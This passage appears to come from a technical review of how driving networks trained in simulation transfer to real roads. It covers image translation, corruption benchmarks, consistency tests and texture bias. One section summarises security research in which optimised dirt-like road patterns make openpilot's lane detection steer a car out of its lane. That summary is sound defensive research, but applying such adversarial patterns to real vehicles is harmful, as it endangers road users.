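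The translation losses made the codes for a simulated bend and a similar real bend more alike, so a controller that had learned to steer through one could steer through the other. The car needed only the real-image encoder and the controller. The simulated driver also swerved at random during training, which supplied examples of recovery that real recordings lack.

The main test was on a private country lane 250 metres long, at 10 km/h and with no other traffic. The network drove 3 km, or twelve lengths of the lane, without a human taking over. When a network trained in the simulator was used without translation, a human had to take over every 9 metres on average, compared with every 23 metres for a car that simply drove straight. A separate controller trained on simulated images that had already been restyled went 28 metres between takeovers, so learning the translation and the steering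 together worked much better.

The team would have picked the wrong network if it had relied on open-loop scores. On real test frames, always steering straight gave the lowest mean steering error, 0.019 on a scale where full lock is 1, because most of the lane is nearly straight. The network that successfully drove 3 km had an error of 0.081. Even when the team weighted bends and straights equally, the separately trained controller had about half the error of the network that drove 3 km.

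The unlabelled photographs came from the same lane, so the result shows transfer to a road whose appearance the network had already learned. The team also drove on quiet public streets in Cambridge in sun, cloud and rain, but did not count interventions there. The team found that the car typically drove well only where the translation was correct, and a person had to take over when the translation turned a parked car into a footpath.

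Richter and colleagues explain one source of such mistakes. Views in *Grand Theft Auto V* usually have sky at the top, where Cityscapes photographs often have trees. A discriminator can therefore identify real photographs by detecting leaves there, so the generator learns to add trees to the sky. Some translators also added a star at the bottom of the image, because the Cityscapes car had one on its bonnet. In both cases, the content gap interfered with correcting the appearance gap.

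To prevent this, they compared patches covering about 7% of an image instead of 30 to 50%, and matched each synthetic patch with real patches of similar content. They also gave their generator the game's data on shape, materials and lighting. In 50,000 paired comparisons, crowd workers consistently judged the enhanced images more realistic than those from every rival method.

An image that looks more real to people is not necessarily more accurate. When Richter and colleagues used the Cityscapes dataset as the target, the enhancer turned dry hills green and gave the roads smoother asphalt. With KITTI as the target, it imitated the noise of the camera used for that dataset. The enhanced images could help train a network to drive in Germany, but they are less suitable for testing how a network responds to road texture, because the new asphalt, though plausible, does not reproduce any particular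 road.

Pasios and Nikolaidis adapted the enhancer to CARLA and measured its effect on training. On Cityscapes photographs, the average pixel-labelling score rose from 16.5 to 30.2 with training images from the newer town, and from 14.7 to 31.9 with images from the older one. The enhancer therefore raised the score far more than the newer town's better scenery did. The road score improved most, rising from 27.8 to 84.9 in the newer town, compared with 91.6 when training on real images. The score for people rose only from 0.6 to 6.4, compared with 28.2 for real images, and the score for traffic lights did not improve.

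This is much more than older methods achieved. Pasios and Nikolaidis review several earlier attempts to train on translated images, most of which gained little or nothing because misplaced objects no longer matched their labels. Enhancement also made no difference when a network trained and ran entirely inside the enhanced simulator. Differences in content probably account for a good deal of the remaining gap of about 20 points, since restyling a CARLA street does not add the missing kinds of people and shopfronts.

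Speed is still a problem for closed-loop tests. Pasios and Nikolaidis cut the time per image from 1.35 seconds to about 0.08 seconds, or 13 frames per second, for one camera on a high-end graphics card, partly by shrinking the network. *REGEN* (2025), which describes a two-stage method for games, notes that a translator for training datasets can be slow, while one for games has to be both fast and convincing. A driving simulator that has to respond in real time has the same two requirements.

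### Transfer without translation

Two experiments give reason to doubt that appearance is the main obstacle. In *End to End Vehicle Lateral Control Using a Single Fisheye Camera* (2018), Toromanoff, Wirbel and colleagues at the car-parts maker Valeo trained a steering network on more than 200 hours of real driving around Paris. They connected it to *Grand Theft Auto V*, where it drove without having trained on any game images. The only evidence is a video, with no distance or count of failures, but it shows that the network could handle some large changes in appearance.

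When the same project's team first let the network steer a real car, it drove worse than expected because the car's camera was calibrated differently from the one that had recorded the training data. The engineers solved the problem by using their replay simulator to find calibration settings that made the two cars' images similar.

A slightly different camera could cause trouble where a whole synthetic city did not, plausibly because it can change the car's apparent heading. If a camera points one degree to the left, a straight road looks as it would if the car had turned one degree to the left, and a steering network should respond to that. By the rule Valeo used to label its warped training images, one degree of heading error requires a correction of 5.3° at the steering wheel, while a change in the colour of the asphalt requires none. The finding also fits the cone experiment by Elmquist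 and colleagues, in which lens distortion mattered more than sensor noise.

Students at the Technion in Haifa trained a modified PilotNet entirely in simulation to steer a racing car between rows of blue and yellow traffic cones (Zadok, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019, *Explorations and Lessons Learned in Building an Autonomous Formula SAE Car*). The real car completed stretches of 100 to 200 metres at 15 to 20 km/h.

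The team used both realism and variety. They modelled the car and cones closely and matched the field of view of the real camera to the simulated one. The focal length for a sensor of width d and a field of view of angle a is

f = d / (2 tan(a/2))

An 11.3 mm sensor with a 60° view needs a focal length of about 9.8 mm. In a laboratory test with cones, the steering output changed more smoothly with a 60° camera than with a 64° one, which makes objects about 8% smaller in the image. Image brightness was also varied by up to 40%, the lighting went through a whole day within a few minutes of recording, and about a tenth of the images had added light reflections. In simulation, the biggest improvement came from moving the camera sideways and correcting the steering label, as Pomerleau had done. The time before the car left the track rose from 6 minutes to 3 hours.

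Outdoors, dazzle from low or direct light still caused wrong steering outputs at a certain time of day and in certain directions, and the team often had to abort the run. The simulated reflections had evidently not prepared the network for real dazzle, though Zadok and colleagues did not test whether the cause was the reflections' shape, their brightness or the way the real camera adjusted its exposure. Cones of known colours on an otherwise empty road are also much easier to detect than faded lane markings in traffic.

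### Changing only the light or the weather

Most comparisons of real and synthetic images mix the appearance gap with the content gap. *PairedGTA* (Chianese, Rossolini and colleagues, 2026) separates them by rendering the same scene in *Grand Theft Auto V* nine times, combining day, sunset and night with sunny, rainy and foggy weather. The camera, street, cars and people stay in place, so in the earlier notation s is fixed and only the image x changes. This is rarely possible with real photographs, because the traffic has moved by the time the light changes.

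The researchers generated more than 100 scenes and used them to test eight networks trained on Cityscapes. The game provides no pixel labels, so they used confident predictions on the sunny daytime image as reference labels. These predictions came from the largest version of SegFormer, one of the eight networks. For each class, they measured the share of those pixels that a network still assigned to the same class in other conditions. SegFormer's average across classes was 79.9% in daytime rain, 76.4% at sunset and 53.2% at night. This method favours SegFormer because its own predictions are the reference.

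The results for the road vary much more between networks. At sunset, SegFormer correctly labelled 97.5% of road pixels, while DDRNet-23, a small network built for speed, correctly labelled only 10.9%. Chianese and colleagues don't report DDRNet-23's results on the sunny daytime images, so it may label the game's roads poorly in any light. But it reached 56.3% in daytime rain, which suggests that the sunset light contributed to its low score. A real sunset may affect these networks differently from the game's.

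In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025) recorded drives in CARLA in clear weather, replayed them in rain, fog and darkness, and trained an image translator on the matching pairs. The translator then turned real clear-weather photographs into bad-weather ones that kept the original labels. In some versions, the team first passed the CARLA images through a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to make them more realistic and to add snow.

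The extra realism did not improve object detection. On real photographs in all conditions, a detector trained with the translator alone had an average precision of 33.0, and the two versions with a diffusion step scored about 32.2. Training with ordinary alterations, such as blur and changes in colour and brightness, gave 32.5, while training with real bad-weather photographs gave 36.4.

For pixel labelling, the team combined several kinds of synthetic image with the ordinary alterations. This raised the overall score from 75.1 to 76.5, compared with 75.9 for the ordinary alterations alone and 78.3 for real bad-weather images. The advantage over the ordinary alterations came from clear-weather photographs. In fog, rain, night and snow, where the mixture was meant to help, the team's separate scores average 75.2 for the full mixture and 75.3 for the ordinary alterations, which are much simpler.

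The evidence on training therefore favors variety over realism, though not overwhelmingly. Variety did better in the direct comparison by Prakash and colleagues, and seven years later easily produced variation performed about as well as added realism. But the enhancer's large gains in CARLA show that realism can matter a great deal when the original images are poor, and no experiment here varied realism and variety independently while keeping the number of images the same. Such an experiment would need four training sets of equal size, combining few or many streets with plain or enhanced rendering, and should end with a test in a real car on a real road.

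Testing a network on a wide range of simulated sunsets can show that it is fragile, but the measured failure rate depends on how often each sunset appears in the test and how accurately the simulator renders it. To predict failures on a particular road, a developer still needs images that match that road and its lighting.

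## Testing driving networks on altered images, 2017 to 2026

Developers can test a network's sensitivity to light without realistic simulation. The simplest way is to take a real camera image, brighten or blur it by a known amount, and check whether the network steers differently. The street and traffic stay the same, so the alteration must have caused any change in steering. These tests take little effort and reveal many weaknesses. But when researchers repeated them in a full-sized car on a public street, the results on recorded images only moderately predicted which alterations made the car fail.

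### Consistency tests

Let x be a camera image, f(x) the network's steering angle, and T an alteration that should not change the right action. The network fails a consistency test if

|f(T(x)) − f(x)| > τ

where τ is a tolerance that the tester chooses. Nobody has to label the correct steering angle, because the reference is the network's own output on the original image. The drawback is that the test misses errors common to both images. A network that steers towards a parked car with and without glare passes.

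The number of failures depends heavily on how large a change in steering the tester tolerates. Suppose a tester alters one image in ten ways and the steering angle changes by 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.3, 1.6, 2.2, 2.8, 4.5 and 9 degrees. The network fails eight tests with a tolerance of 0.5 degrees, four with 2 degrees and one with 5 degrees.

The geometry of the car suggests a less arbitrary choice. If a steering error at the front wheels lasts for t seconds, a car with speed v and distance L between its axles drifts sideways by roughly v²t²/2L times the error in radians. To keep the drift below D, the tolerance has to be

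τ = 2LD / (v²t²)

The car in the earlier example had 2.8 metres between its axles and 90 cm to spare on each side. It can tolerate a steering error of about 0.08° for three seconds at 72 km/h, or about 1° at 20 km/h. An error on a single frame matters much less. At 72 km/h and 30 frames per second, a 1° error turns the car by only about a quarter of a degree, which the network can correct on the next frame. A fixed tolerance for single images can therefore be too strict for brief errors and too lenient for lasting ones.

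The alteration must also leave the correct action unchanged. A sideways shift of the image, for example, looks like a change of heading, so the car should steer differently. Adding dense fog also changes the correct action, because the car should slow down.

Early testing tools did not always meet this condition. DeepXplore (2017) changed the lighting and covered parts of the image with small rectangles. DeepTest (2018) added blur, rain and fog, but also rotated, shifted and skewed the images. DeepRoad (2018) used image translation to turn clear scenes into snowy and rainy ones. DeepTest and DeepRoad each reported thousands of inconsistent outputs from steering networks built for a public challenge run by the online school Udacity. Those counts depend on the tolerance and do not show how many of the inconsistencies would have mattered on a road. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) also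 object, in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, that DeepTest's rotations, shifts and skews do not correspond to realistic driving. NVIDIA's MAPA test avoided this problem by using two real drives.

### Corruption benchmarks

A corruption benchmark tests every network on the same altered images, usually with each alteration at several fixed severities. ImageNet-C, a test set for image classifiers, established this approach in 2019, and OpticsBench later applied it to lens blur. *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) extends it to real driving video, applying 12 kinds of camera degradation at five severities to ten clips, which produces 600 altered clips.

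Equal steps on a severity scale can have unequal effects. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) tests a driving model on images darkened at three severities. The model's planned path was on average 0.39 metres from the human driver's on normal images, 0.40 metres at the middle severity and 0.91 metres at the highest. Almost all of the increase came between the middle and highest severities, which an average over all three would hide.

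To compare networks, a benchmark can divide each network's score on altered images by its score on clean ones. For K alterations, the relative robustness is

R = (1/K) Σ (Sₖ / S_clean) × 100%

Here Sₖ is the score under alteration k. This formula has a weakness that appears in real results. *GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven driving models on NAVSIM, the open-loop benchmark of four-second plans. Most were vision-language-action models, which build a driving network on a large model trained on images and text. The paper tested them with every camera image blurred, halved in brightness, motion-blurred, heavily compressed or given added noise.

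The model AutoVLA scored 89.48 on clean images and averaged 83.92 over the five alterations, a relative robustness of 93.8%. A version of the model NoRD trained only by imitation scored 76.57 on clean images and averaged 75.88 on altered ones, a relative robustness of 99.1%. AutoVLA planned better on altered images than NoRD did on clean ones despite its lower relative robustness, so the relative score is useful only alongside the absolute score.

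The models' ranking also changed with the conditions. Of the 55 possible pairs, 17 (nearly a third) swapped places between clean images and simulated snow. Kendall's rank correlation was therefore (38 − 17)/55, or 0.38, which is the number of pairs that kept their order minus the number that swapped, divided by the total.

Fu and colleagues also trained a planner on a mixture of clean, blurred and darkened images. This cut its average loss under blur and darkness from 2.20 points to 0.38 without lowering the clean score. In one training run, it cut the average loss under the other three alterations by 0.61 points, but almost all of that improvement came from motion blur. The planner had learned to handle blur but not poor images in general, so testing a network on the same alterations it was trained on will overstate its robustness to new ones.

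NAVSIM scores the planned path instead of the raw change in output, which partly answers the objection that a large change may be harmless. Small changes in the path can also be serious. For one planner, Fu and colleagues found that about 1.2% of scenes had two sampled plans within a metre of each other whose scores differed by at least 50 points out of 100. Presumably only one of the two plans clipped an obstacle or left the road.

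### When glare or dirt covers a hazard

Altering the whole image lowers its general quality and may also hide the one road user that the car has to avoid. To separate these two effects, Guo and Song (2026), in *Hidden Hazards*, chose 691 recorded scenes with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist in the car's path. They placed the same patch of glare or dirt either over that road user or at the same height on the far side of the image.

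AutoVLA's five-second plans hit road users more often when dirt or glare covered the hazard than when it was elsewhere in the image. On clean images, 16.1% of the plans hit a road user. Dirt over the hazard raised this to 20.9%, while the same dirt elsewhere gave 16.9%, a change from the clean images small enough to be chance. Moderate glare gave 19.9% over the hazard and 15.7% elsewhere. In 92% of the scenes where dirt caused a new collision, the plan covered more distance than it had with the clean image, as if the road were clear.

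The effect of glare also depended on how long it lasted. AutoVLA takes in four frames covering the last second and a half. Strong glare over the hazard in all four frames raised the collision rate to 20.9%, but the same glare in only the latest frame left it at 16.6%, close to the rate on unaltered images. A test on single images can therefore exaggerate the danger of a brief flash when the network also receives earlier frames.

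Another model, Qwen-Drive, fits this pattern less well. Moderate glare away from the hazard raised its collision rate by a statistically significant 2.8 percentage points, while stronger glare over the hazard raised it by only 0.7. Fog, which hides no single area completely, raised it by 8.7 points from 2.4% on unaltered images. Hiding the hazard is therefore an important cause of bad plans, but not the only one.

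These are still open-loop results, so the collisions occur in plans that no car carried out. AutoVLA's collision rate on unaltered images is so high because many of its plans continue at the current speed towards a stationary car that the human driver stopped behind. Nearly all the first contacts came more than three seconds into the plan, by which time a real car would have replanned many times.

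### Camera failures injected into a simulated car

An earlier study, *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020), did let the network drive. Ceccarelli and Secci listed the ways each part of a camera could fail, from the lens to the image processor. They then wrote software to imitate the resulting images and fed these to a driving network in CARLA. This method of deliberately introducing faults to see how a system responds is called fault injection.

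The network made 150 drives with clean images and 150 with each of 17 camera failures, for a total of 2,700 drives and about 80 simulated hours. A drive succeeded if the car reached its destination in time without a collision. The car collided four times with clean images, five times with a single dead pixel and six times with faint stripes across the picture. The worst results came from a completely black image, heavy blur, strong noise, condensation on the lens and a broken lens.

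Most of the collisions happened in turns. Some drives on straight roads succeeded even with a black image, because the car kept going straight and hit nothing. A success rate should therefore be compared with that of a car that receives only black images on the same route.

Blur and noise caused some of the worst failures even though the network had trained on images with both, which may be because the alterations were so strong. The blur averaged each pixel over a square 12 pixels wide, about 3% of the width of the network's 384-pixel-wide image. The same square would cover only about 1% of the width of a KITTI photograph, which is roughly 1,240 pixels wide, so a severity given in pixels is hard to interpret without the image size.

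Ceccarelli and Secci also ran six object detectors on altered KITTI photographs, and chromatic aberration reduced performance surprisingly sharply. The four detectors that use a single camera had an average precision between 86 and 89 on clean images. This fell to between 23 and 56 with the milder of two levels of colour fringing and no added blur, and to between 7 and 34 with the stronger level.

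This appears to contradict OpticsBench, where stronger colour separation did not reduce accuracy. But Ceccarelli and Secci describe two incremental levels of fringing without giving widths in pixels, so it is unclear how their fringing compares with the fringe of about one pixel in the earlier lens example. The detectors also had to place each box with at least 70% overlap, which makes the score sensitive to displaced edges. In CARLA, the stronger fringing was not among the five worst failures. The result is good evidence that severe fringing can ruin a detector, but we can't infer much from it about the fringes of a working car camera.

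Lens flare lowered the scores as well, in one case from 89 to 57. The researchers left it out of the driving tests because real flare depends on the sun's position and the car's movement. Flare placed at random in every frame would jump about, while real flare moves smoothly as the car turns. A network that combines several frames might respond quite differently to the two.

### The same alterations in two simulators

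Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco made a broader comparison in 2025, using 32 of the 38 kinds of alteration they had collected from earlier research. They set the highest of five severities by strengthening each alteration until they could no longer make out the scene, then going back one step.

They tested SegFormer, which labels every pixel, on computer-generated street images. They also had versions of DAVE-2, the 2016 NVIDIA design that became PilotNet, control steering and speed in two simple driving simulators, one from Udacity and one for a toy-sized vehicle called the Donkey Car. Each driving figure below comes from 50 drives across ten roads and five severities. The pixel-labelling score is the same overlap measure as before.

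| Alteration | Pixel labelling | Successful drives, Udacity | Successful drives, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 100% | 100% |
| Scattered black and white pixels | 41 | 96% | 100% |
| Snow | 64 | 30% | 96% |
| Swapped or inverted colours | 50 | 24% | 82% |
| Changed contrast | 66 | 90% | 52% |
| Increased saturation | 65 | 68% | 46% |

Scattered pixels did as much damage to SegFormer's labelling as any alteration in the study but barely affected DAVE-2's driving. Changes in contrast badly affected the driving in the Donkey Car simulator but had little effect on the labelling. A ranking of alterations for one network therefore cannot simply be applied to another. This does not prove that tests on fixed images are useless, because SegFormer and DAVE-2 are very different networks.

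The difference between the simulators is harder to explain. The team suspects it comes from how the cars move, since only the Udacity simulator models wheel grip, but each simulator also had its own scenery and trained network. The types of failure also differed. With increased saturation, all 27 failures in the Donkey Car simulator were timeouts, and the car never left the road.

The team then trained the Udacity network further on altered images and tested it in the simulator's own weather. On the same set of test roads, the number of drives that left the road fell from 12 to 6 in fog, from 8 to 3 in rain and from 5 to 3 in normal conditions. The extra images came from two new roads, so the network was trained on more roads as well as on altered images. Training a second copy on unaltered images from those roads would have separated the two effects.

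### Closed-loop benchmarks in 2026

By 2026, CARLA had several benchmarks for complete driving networks. Bench2Drive, the most widely used, has 220 short routes. A variant, Bench2Drive-Robust, adds camera failures, delayed controls and errors in the car's measurements of its own state, according to Guo and Song.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) uses 100 pairs of routes with the same location and traffic, but one route in each pair contains something new, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian or an unfamiliar obstacle. Across seven trained models, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% of its original value. In the most extreme test, which put a wall across the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it, all four of the stronger models went from nearly perfect scores to zero.

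Most of these changes alter the content of the scene rather than the camera image. PlanT 2.0 had the largest drop in success rate, 31.8%, but it does not use a camera. The simulator gives it the positions of objects directly, so better handling of glare or blur would not have helped it. Paired routes would still be a good design for testing camera effects.

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports a closed-loop test in which five models drove ten Bench2Drive routes with image noise at the strongest of five levels. All five models' driving scores rose when the models adjusted themselves to the noisy images. Where the researchers had tried several settings, they reported the highest-scoring one, which makes the gains look larger than a developer should expect.

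Altering images during a closed-loop test takes time, and delay alone can make a network drive badly. *SWIFT* (2026) describes an experiment that delayed a network's commands on Bench2Drive without changing the images. The driving score was 75.6 with a delay of 100 milliseconds, 50.2 with 500 and 11.3 with 1,000, although the network also made fewer decisions per second as the delay grew. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco had excluded a zoom blur because their software took about 96 milliseconds per image, and a simulator running at 30 frames per second allows only 33.

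The scores can also be misleading. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly measured how long a car stood still. The correlation between the two was 0.97 across eight models. A network that stops at a patch of glare and stays there would therefore get a high comfort score. Correcting the formula reduced the correlation to 0.06.

### Altered images in a real car

*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026), a study from Munich, reports the best test so far of whether results on recorded images carry over to the road. The test used a Volkswagen Passat on a public street with bends, parked cars and no lane markings. The steering network, again modelled on DAVE-2, was trained on about 292,000 images of the same street.

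The team first ran an ordinary consistency test. They applied about 40 alterations at five severities to 3,840 images from a recorded drive, and measured the average squared change in steering. Then, while the car drove at 20 km/h, an onboard computer altered the live camera images before the network received them. The team began with the highest severity and tried lower ones if the car failed.

Alterations that changed the steering more on the recording tended to cause more failures on the street, with a rank correlation of 0.56. None of the five combinations of alteration and severity that ranked highest on the recording was among the top five for failures on the street. This second result is weaker than it sounds because the team lists only one outcome in the car for each combination, so dozens of combinations must have tied for the highest failure rate.

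Image alterations that changed the steering more on the recording did not always cause worse driving. Simulated raindrops produced a mean squared change in steering of 0.80, yet the car completed its route with raindrops at the highest severity. A blur like that of frosted glass produced a change of only 0.23, but it made the car steer too sharply and fail at the three highest severities. A filter that removed gradual changes in brightness produced a change of 0.10, and the car hit an obstacle after covering 96% of the route.

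A strict tolerance would not have solved the problem. A test that allowed no steering change of more than a sixth of a turn of the wheel on any recorded frame would have rejected all but one of the alterations, including about 20 with which the car completed the route at the highest severity.

The altered images were more useful for training. Lambertenghi and colleagues added one randomly altered copy of each training image and retrained the network. They then compared the original and retrained networks in real conditions: a wet road, mud on the windscreen, raindrops and sun glare. Each network made three drives in each condition. The original completed one of its 12 drives, and the retrained network completed all 12. In sun glare, all three of the original network's drives ended in a collision, two of them after about 14% of the route.

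The team alternated the two networks, so a change in the weather is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The retrained network had twice as many training images, and the team did not test a network trained on duplicates of the clean ones. Both networks were also tested on the street where they had trained. The result is still encouraging because the filters were fairly crude. The simulated reflections in the Technion's racing project had not prepared its car for real dazzle. The Munich team used a much wider range of alterations and applied them to real photographs, and either difference could explain its better result.

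Smaller vehicles make it cheaper to compare simulation with reality. Li and Okhrin (2023), in *A Platform-Agnostic Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, trained several controllers by trial and error in simulation and ran them on small robot cars called Duckiebots. One controller steered directly from camera images, while another received the car's position and angle in the lane from a separate perception module. The image-based controller roughly matched or beat the other in simulation but failed on the physical track, where the controller with the perception module followed the lane smoothly.

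Separating perception from control does not by itself solve the problem. A third controller also had a separate perception stage, a neural network that estimated the car's position from the image, and it failed on the track too. The researchers had configured the successful controller's perception module for each platform, so they had already done part of the work of transfer. Still, no one could have identified the one controller that worked from the simulated scores alone.

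UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping, lets a manufacturer use simulation, especially for situations that are difficult to create on a test track or a road. The manufacturer has to state what the simulation covers, show that it is valid for the scenario in question, and show that its results correlate with physical tests. A simulator that predicts a car's behaviour well in fog would therefore still need separate evidence for a low sun.

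## Road texture as a cue and as a source of error, 2018 to 2026

Road texture is the visible variation in a road's surface, including the grain of the asphalt, repair patches, sealed cracks, tyre marks, worn or half-removed lane markings, shadows and the shine of a wet road. A driving network can't learn to ignore all of it, because on many roads the surface and its edges are the only evidence of where the road goes. But some of these patterns also look like lane lines. In simulated tests, ordinary shadows and road damage make lane detection moderately worse on average, and patterns designed to mislead it can cause a car to leave its lane. There is much less evidence on how steering changes when only the asphalt changes.

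### Roads without lane lines

On a country lane with no paint, a network has to find the boundary between asphalt and grass, which differ in colour and texture. Texture can also make driving harder for a network on a busy highway. Bojarski and colleagues show a bridge near their New Jersey office where the paving is clean at one point and covered in repairs 50 metres further on. They expected hand-written rules to work on the clean part but have difficulty with the rest. Later versions of PilotNet also output lane boundaries where none were painted, so the network must have inferred them from other cues.

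Mütze, Grabowsky and colleagues (2024), in *On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation*, measured how much a network can learn from texture. They trained networks on altered versions of Cityscapes to label every pixel of a street image. One version kept texture and colour but destroyed shape by filling random cells with pieces of road, building or foliage. Another kept shape and colour but smoothed the texture away. On ordinary photographs, the network trained on texture scored 20.1 on the overlap measure, the one trained on shape 42.2, and one trained on unaltered images 65.2.

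The texture network did best on things that cover large areas, including the road, but was bad at finding their edges. It correctly labelled 37% of the pixels near a boundary, compared with 56% for the shape network. Steering depends more on the edge of the road than on its middle, so texture alone would probably be a poor guide even on an unmarked lane.

### What PilotNet's saliency maps show

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that seem to matter most to a network's output. The maps that Bojarski and colleagues published for PilotNet highlight the boundary between grass and pavement on a narrow unmarked road, and the lower parts of parked cars on a residential street without markings. At a busy junction, the map highlights lines that run in the direction of travel but not the crosswalk lines, which run almost at right angles to it. A human driver might well use the same cues.

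Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*, describe how they made such maps. Each of PilotNet's five convolutional layers produces a set of feature maps, which are grids of numbers that are large wherever the layer responds strongly. The software averages the maps within each layer k to get a single grid Aₖ. It then starts at the last layer and works back towards the image:

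M₅ = A₅,  Mₖ = Aₖ × U(Mₖ₊₁)

Here U enlarges a grid to the size of the one before it. A part of the image ends up bright only if every layer responded strongly there.

This calculation leaves out the later layers, which turn the features into a steering command. A highlighted region therefore shows where the network responded, but the steering might not depend on it. The team tested this on 200 images by moving the highlighted regions sideways while keeping the background still, and then doing the reverse. Moving the highlighted regions changed the steering almost as much as moving the whole image, and moving the background changed it much less.

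That is good evidence that the highlighted regions usually matter, although the team made this result easier to get by widening each region by 30 pixels before moving it. If the images were about as small as PilotNet's early 209-by-65 inputs, 30 pixels would be nearly half the height, and the highlighted part may have included much of the road. The published result is also a median, which could hide a few images where the background had a large effect.

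The maps cannot show which property of a region the network uses. A highlight along the grass could mean that the network responds to the edge, the green colour or the rough texture, and networks that rely on different properties would fail on different roads. Bojarski and colleagues concluded in 2017 that PilotNet ignored structures irrelevant to driving, but two years later the team found networks steering by traces of the warping it had applied to the images. A map would have looked much the same whether the network was responding to a lane line or to the warping of the pixels around it.

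### Do networks prefer texture to shape?

The idea that image networks depend too much on texture comes largely from one experiment. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used software to combine the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 of these images and asked people and four convolutional networks (CNNs) to put each into one of 16 categories. The networks had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The score was

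shape bias = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ)

where nₛ is the number of answers that matched the shape and nₜ the number that matched the texture. Answers that matched neither did not count.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for the classifier ResNet-50 and between 17% and 43% for the other three networks. The team then trained a ResNet-50 on photographs that software had repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the object. This network had a shape bias of 81%. Domain randomization uses the same idea. The repainted photographs also improved object detection. When a detector used a network trained on both ordinary and repainted photographs, and then again on ordinary ones, its mAP@50 on everyday objects rose from 70.7 to 75.1.

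Later researchers questioned the test. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that the elephant skin covered the background as well as the cat, which gave texture an advantage. In addition, people answered by clicking outline icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted images had.

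Burgert and colleagues avoided the conflict between cues by removing one cue at a time. When they smoothed away the texture, a ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy. When they cut each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which breaks up local shapes, it kept 28%, while people kept 76%. On these shuffled images, the same network trained with a more modern method kept 62%, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional design, kept 65%.

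*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new test built from clearly recognisable shapes and textures. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on this test, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the original images. The large pretrained model families OpenCLIP and DINOv2 preferred shape. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that models that answer questions about images also prefer shape, with a shape bias of about 53 to 74%.

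In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) compared 43 classifiers using another measure and still found that convolutional networks tended towards texture, while transformers, a newer kind of network, were almost balanced between shape and texture. Their score is relative to the average of the networks they tested, so it is better for ranking networks than for showing that any one of them depends mainly on texture.

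The 2018 result was probably too strong as a general statement about convolutional networks. However, Burgert and colleagues' finding about local shape still leaves a problem for driving. A sealed crack has a different texture from a painted line, but a short piece of either is a thin streak with two parallel edges, so a network that relies on local shape could confuse them.

Researchers have only partly tested these ideas on driving images, and none of the networks in these studies steered a car. Heinert and colleagues also applied their measure to 23 pixel-labelling networks, using Cityscapes and a set of more general scenes. *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery* (2026) found that networks trained on real near-infrared images from cars relied more on shape than networks trained on synthetic ones. This suggests that training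 on simulated surfaces can make a network rely more on texture.

### Patches designed to mislead a car

In *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020, appeared at a security conference in 2021), Sato, Shen and colleagues tested texture on a system that does steer, openpilot's automated lane centring. A network detects the lane lines, and a separate controller steers towards the middle of the lane. The team computed patterns that looked like dirt on a road repair but made the network detect bent lane lines. The real lane lines stayed visible, and the dirt was always darker than the paint.

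The team used software to add the patches to 80 recordings of real driving and warped later frames to match the car's changed path, much as NVIDIA's replay simulator does. An attack counted as a success if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, which the team took as a driver's average reaction time. Between 97.5% and 100% of attacks succeeded, depending on how faint the pattern was, and the car took about 0.9 seconds on average to leave the lane.

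The effect had to last over many frames because Openpilot limits how fast the steering can turn. At 72 km/h, a completely wrong output on one frame would move the car less than a third of a millimetre before the next frame. By the same reasoning, a crack that runs along the lane should be more dangerous than one that crosses it.

No test put a full-size patch in front of a moving car. In one, the team printed a road and a patch at one-twelfth scale and placed openpilot's real camera device in front of them. The software's intended steering angle was 24.5° to the left, compared with 0.9° to the right without the patch. In another, the team fed false lane detections directly into the software on a real Toyota, with no patch on the road, and the car hit cardboard boxes in all ten trials. The attack also required detailed knowledge of the system, and the team tested it only on openpilot, though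 on three versions with different lane-detection networks.

One of the team's comparisons is more relevant to ordinary roads. The researchers drew a single solid white line on the road instead of dirt, trying many positions and keeping the most harmful. The line sent the car out of its lane in 54% of scenarios when they had 36 metres of road to draw on, but in only 2.5% when they had 12 metres. These rates are probably too high for real roads, because a leftover marking would not usually lie in the worst possible place.

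The road in that comparison still had its real lane lines. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) cites an earlier experiment in which a few small stickers on a road without lane lines led a Tesla Model S towards the adjacent lane. Old markings are therefore likely to cause the most trouble where the current ones have worn away or a road crew has not yet painted them.

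Newer planners can also fail, but whether they do depends heavily on the patch's design. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested four planners with patches optimised to cause collisions. On one recorded drive, an optimised patch succeeded against all four. A patch of random texture left the collision rates unchanged. Across all the recorded drives, the optimised patches were much less effective against one of the planners, with a collision rate of at most 3.7%. Success with an optimised patch proves that some pattern can defeat the network, but it is little evidence of how often ordinary dirt will do so.

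### Shadows, cracks and repairs

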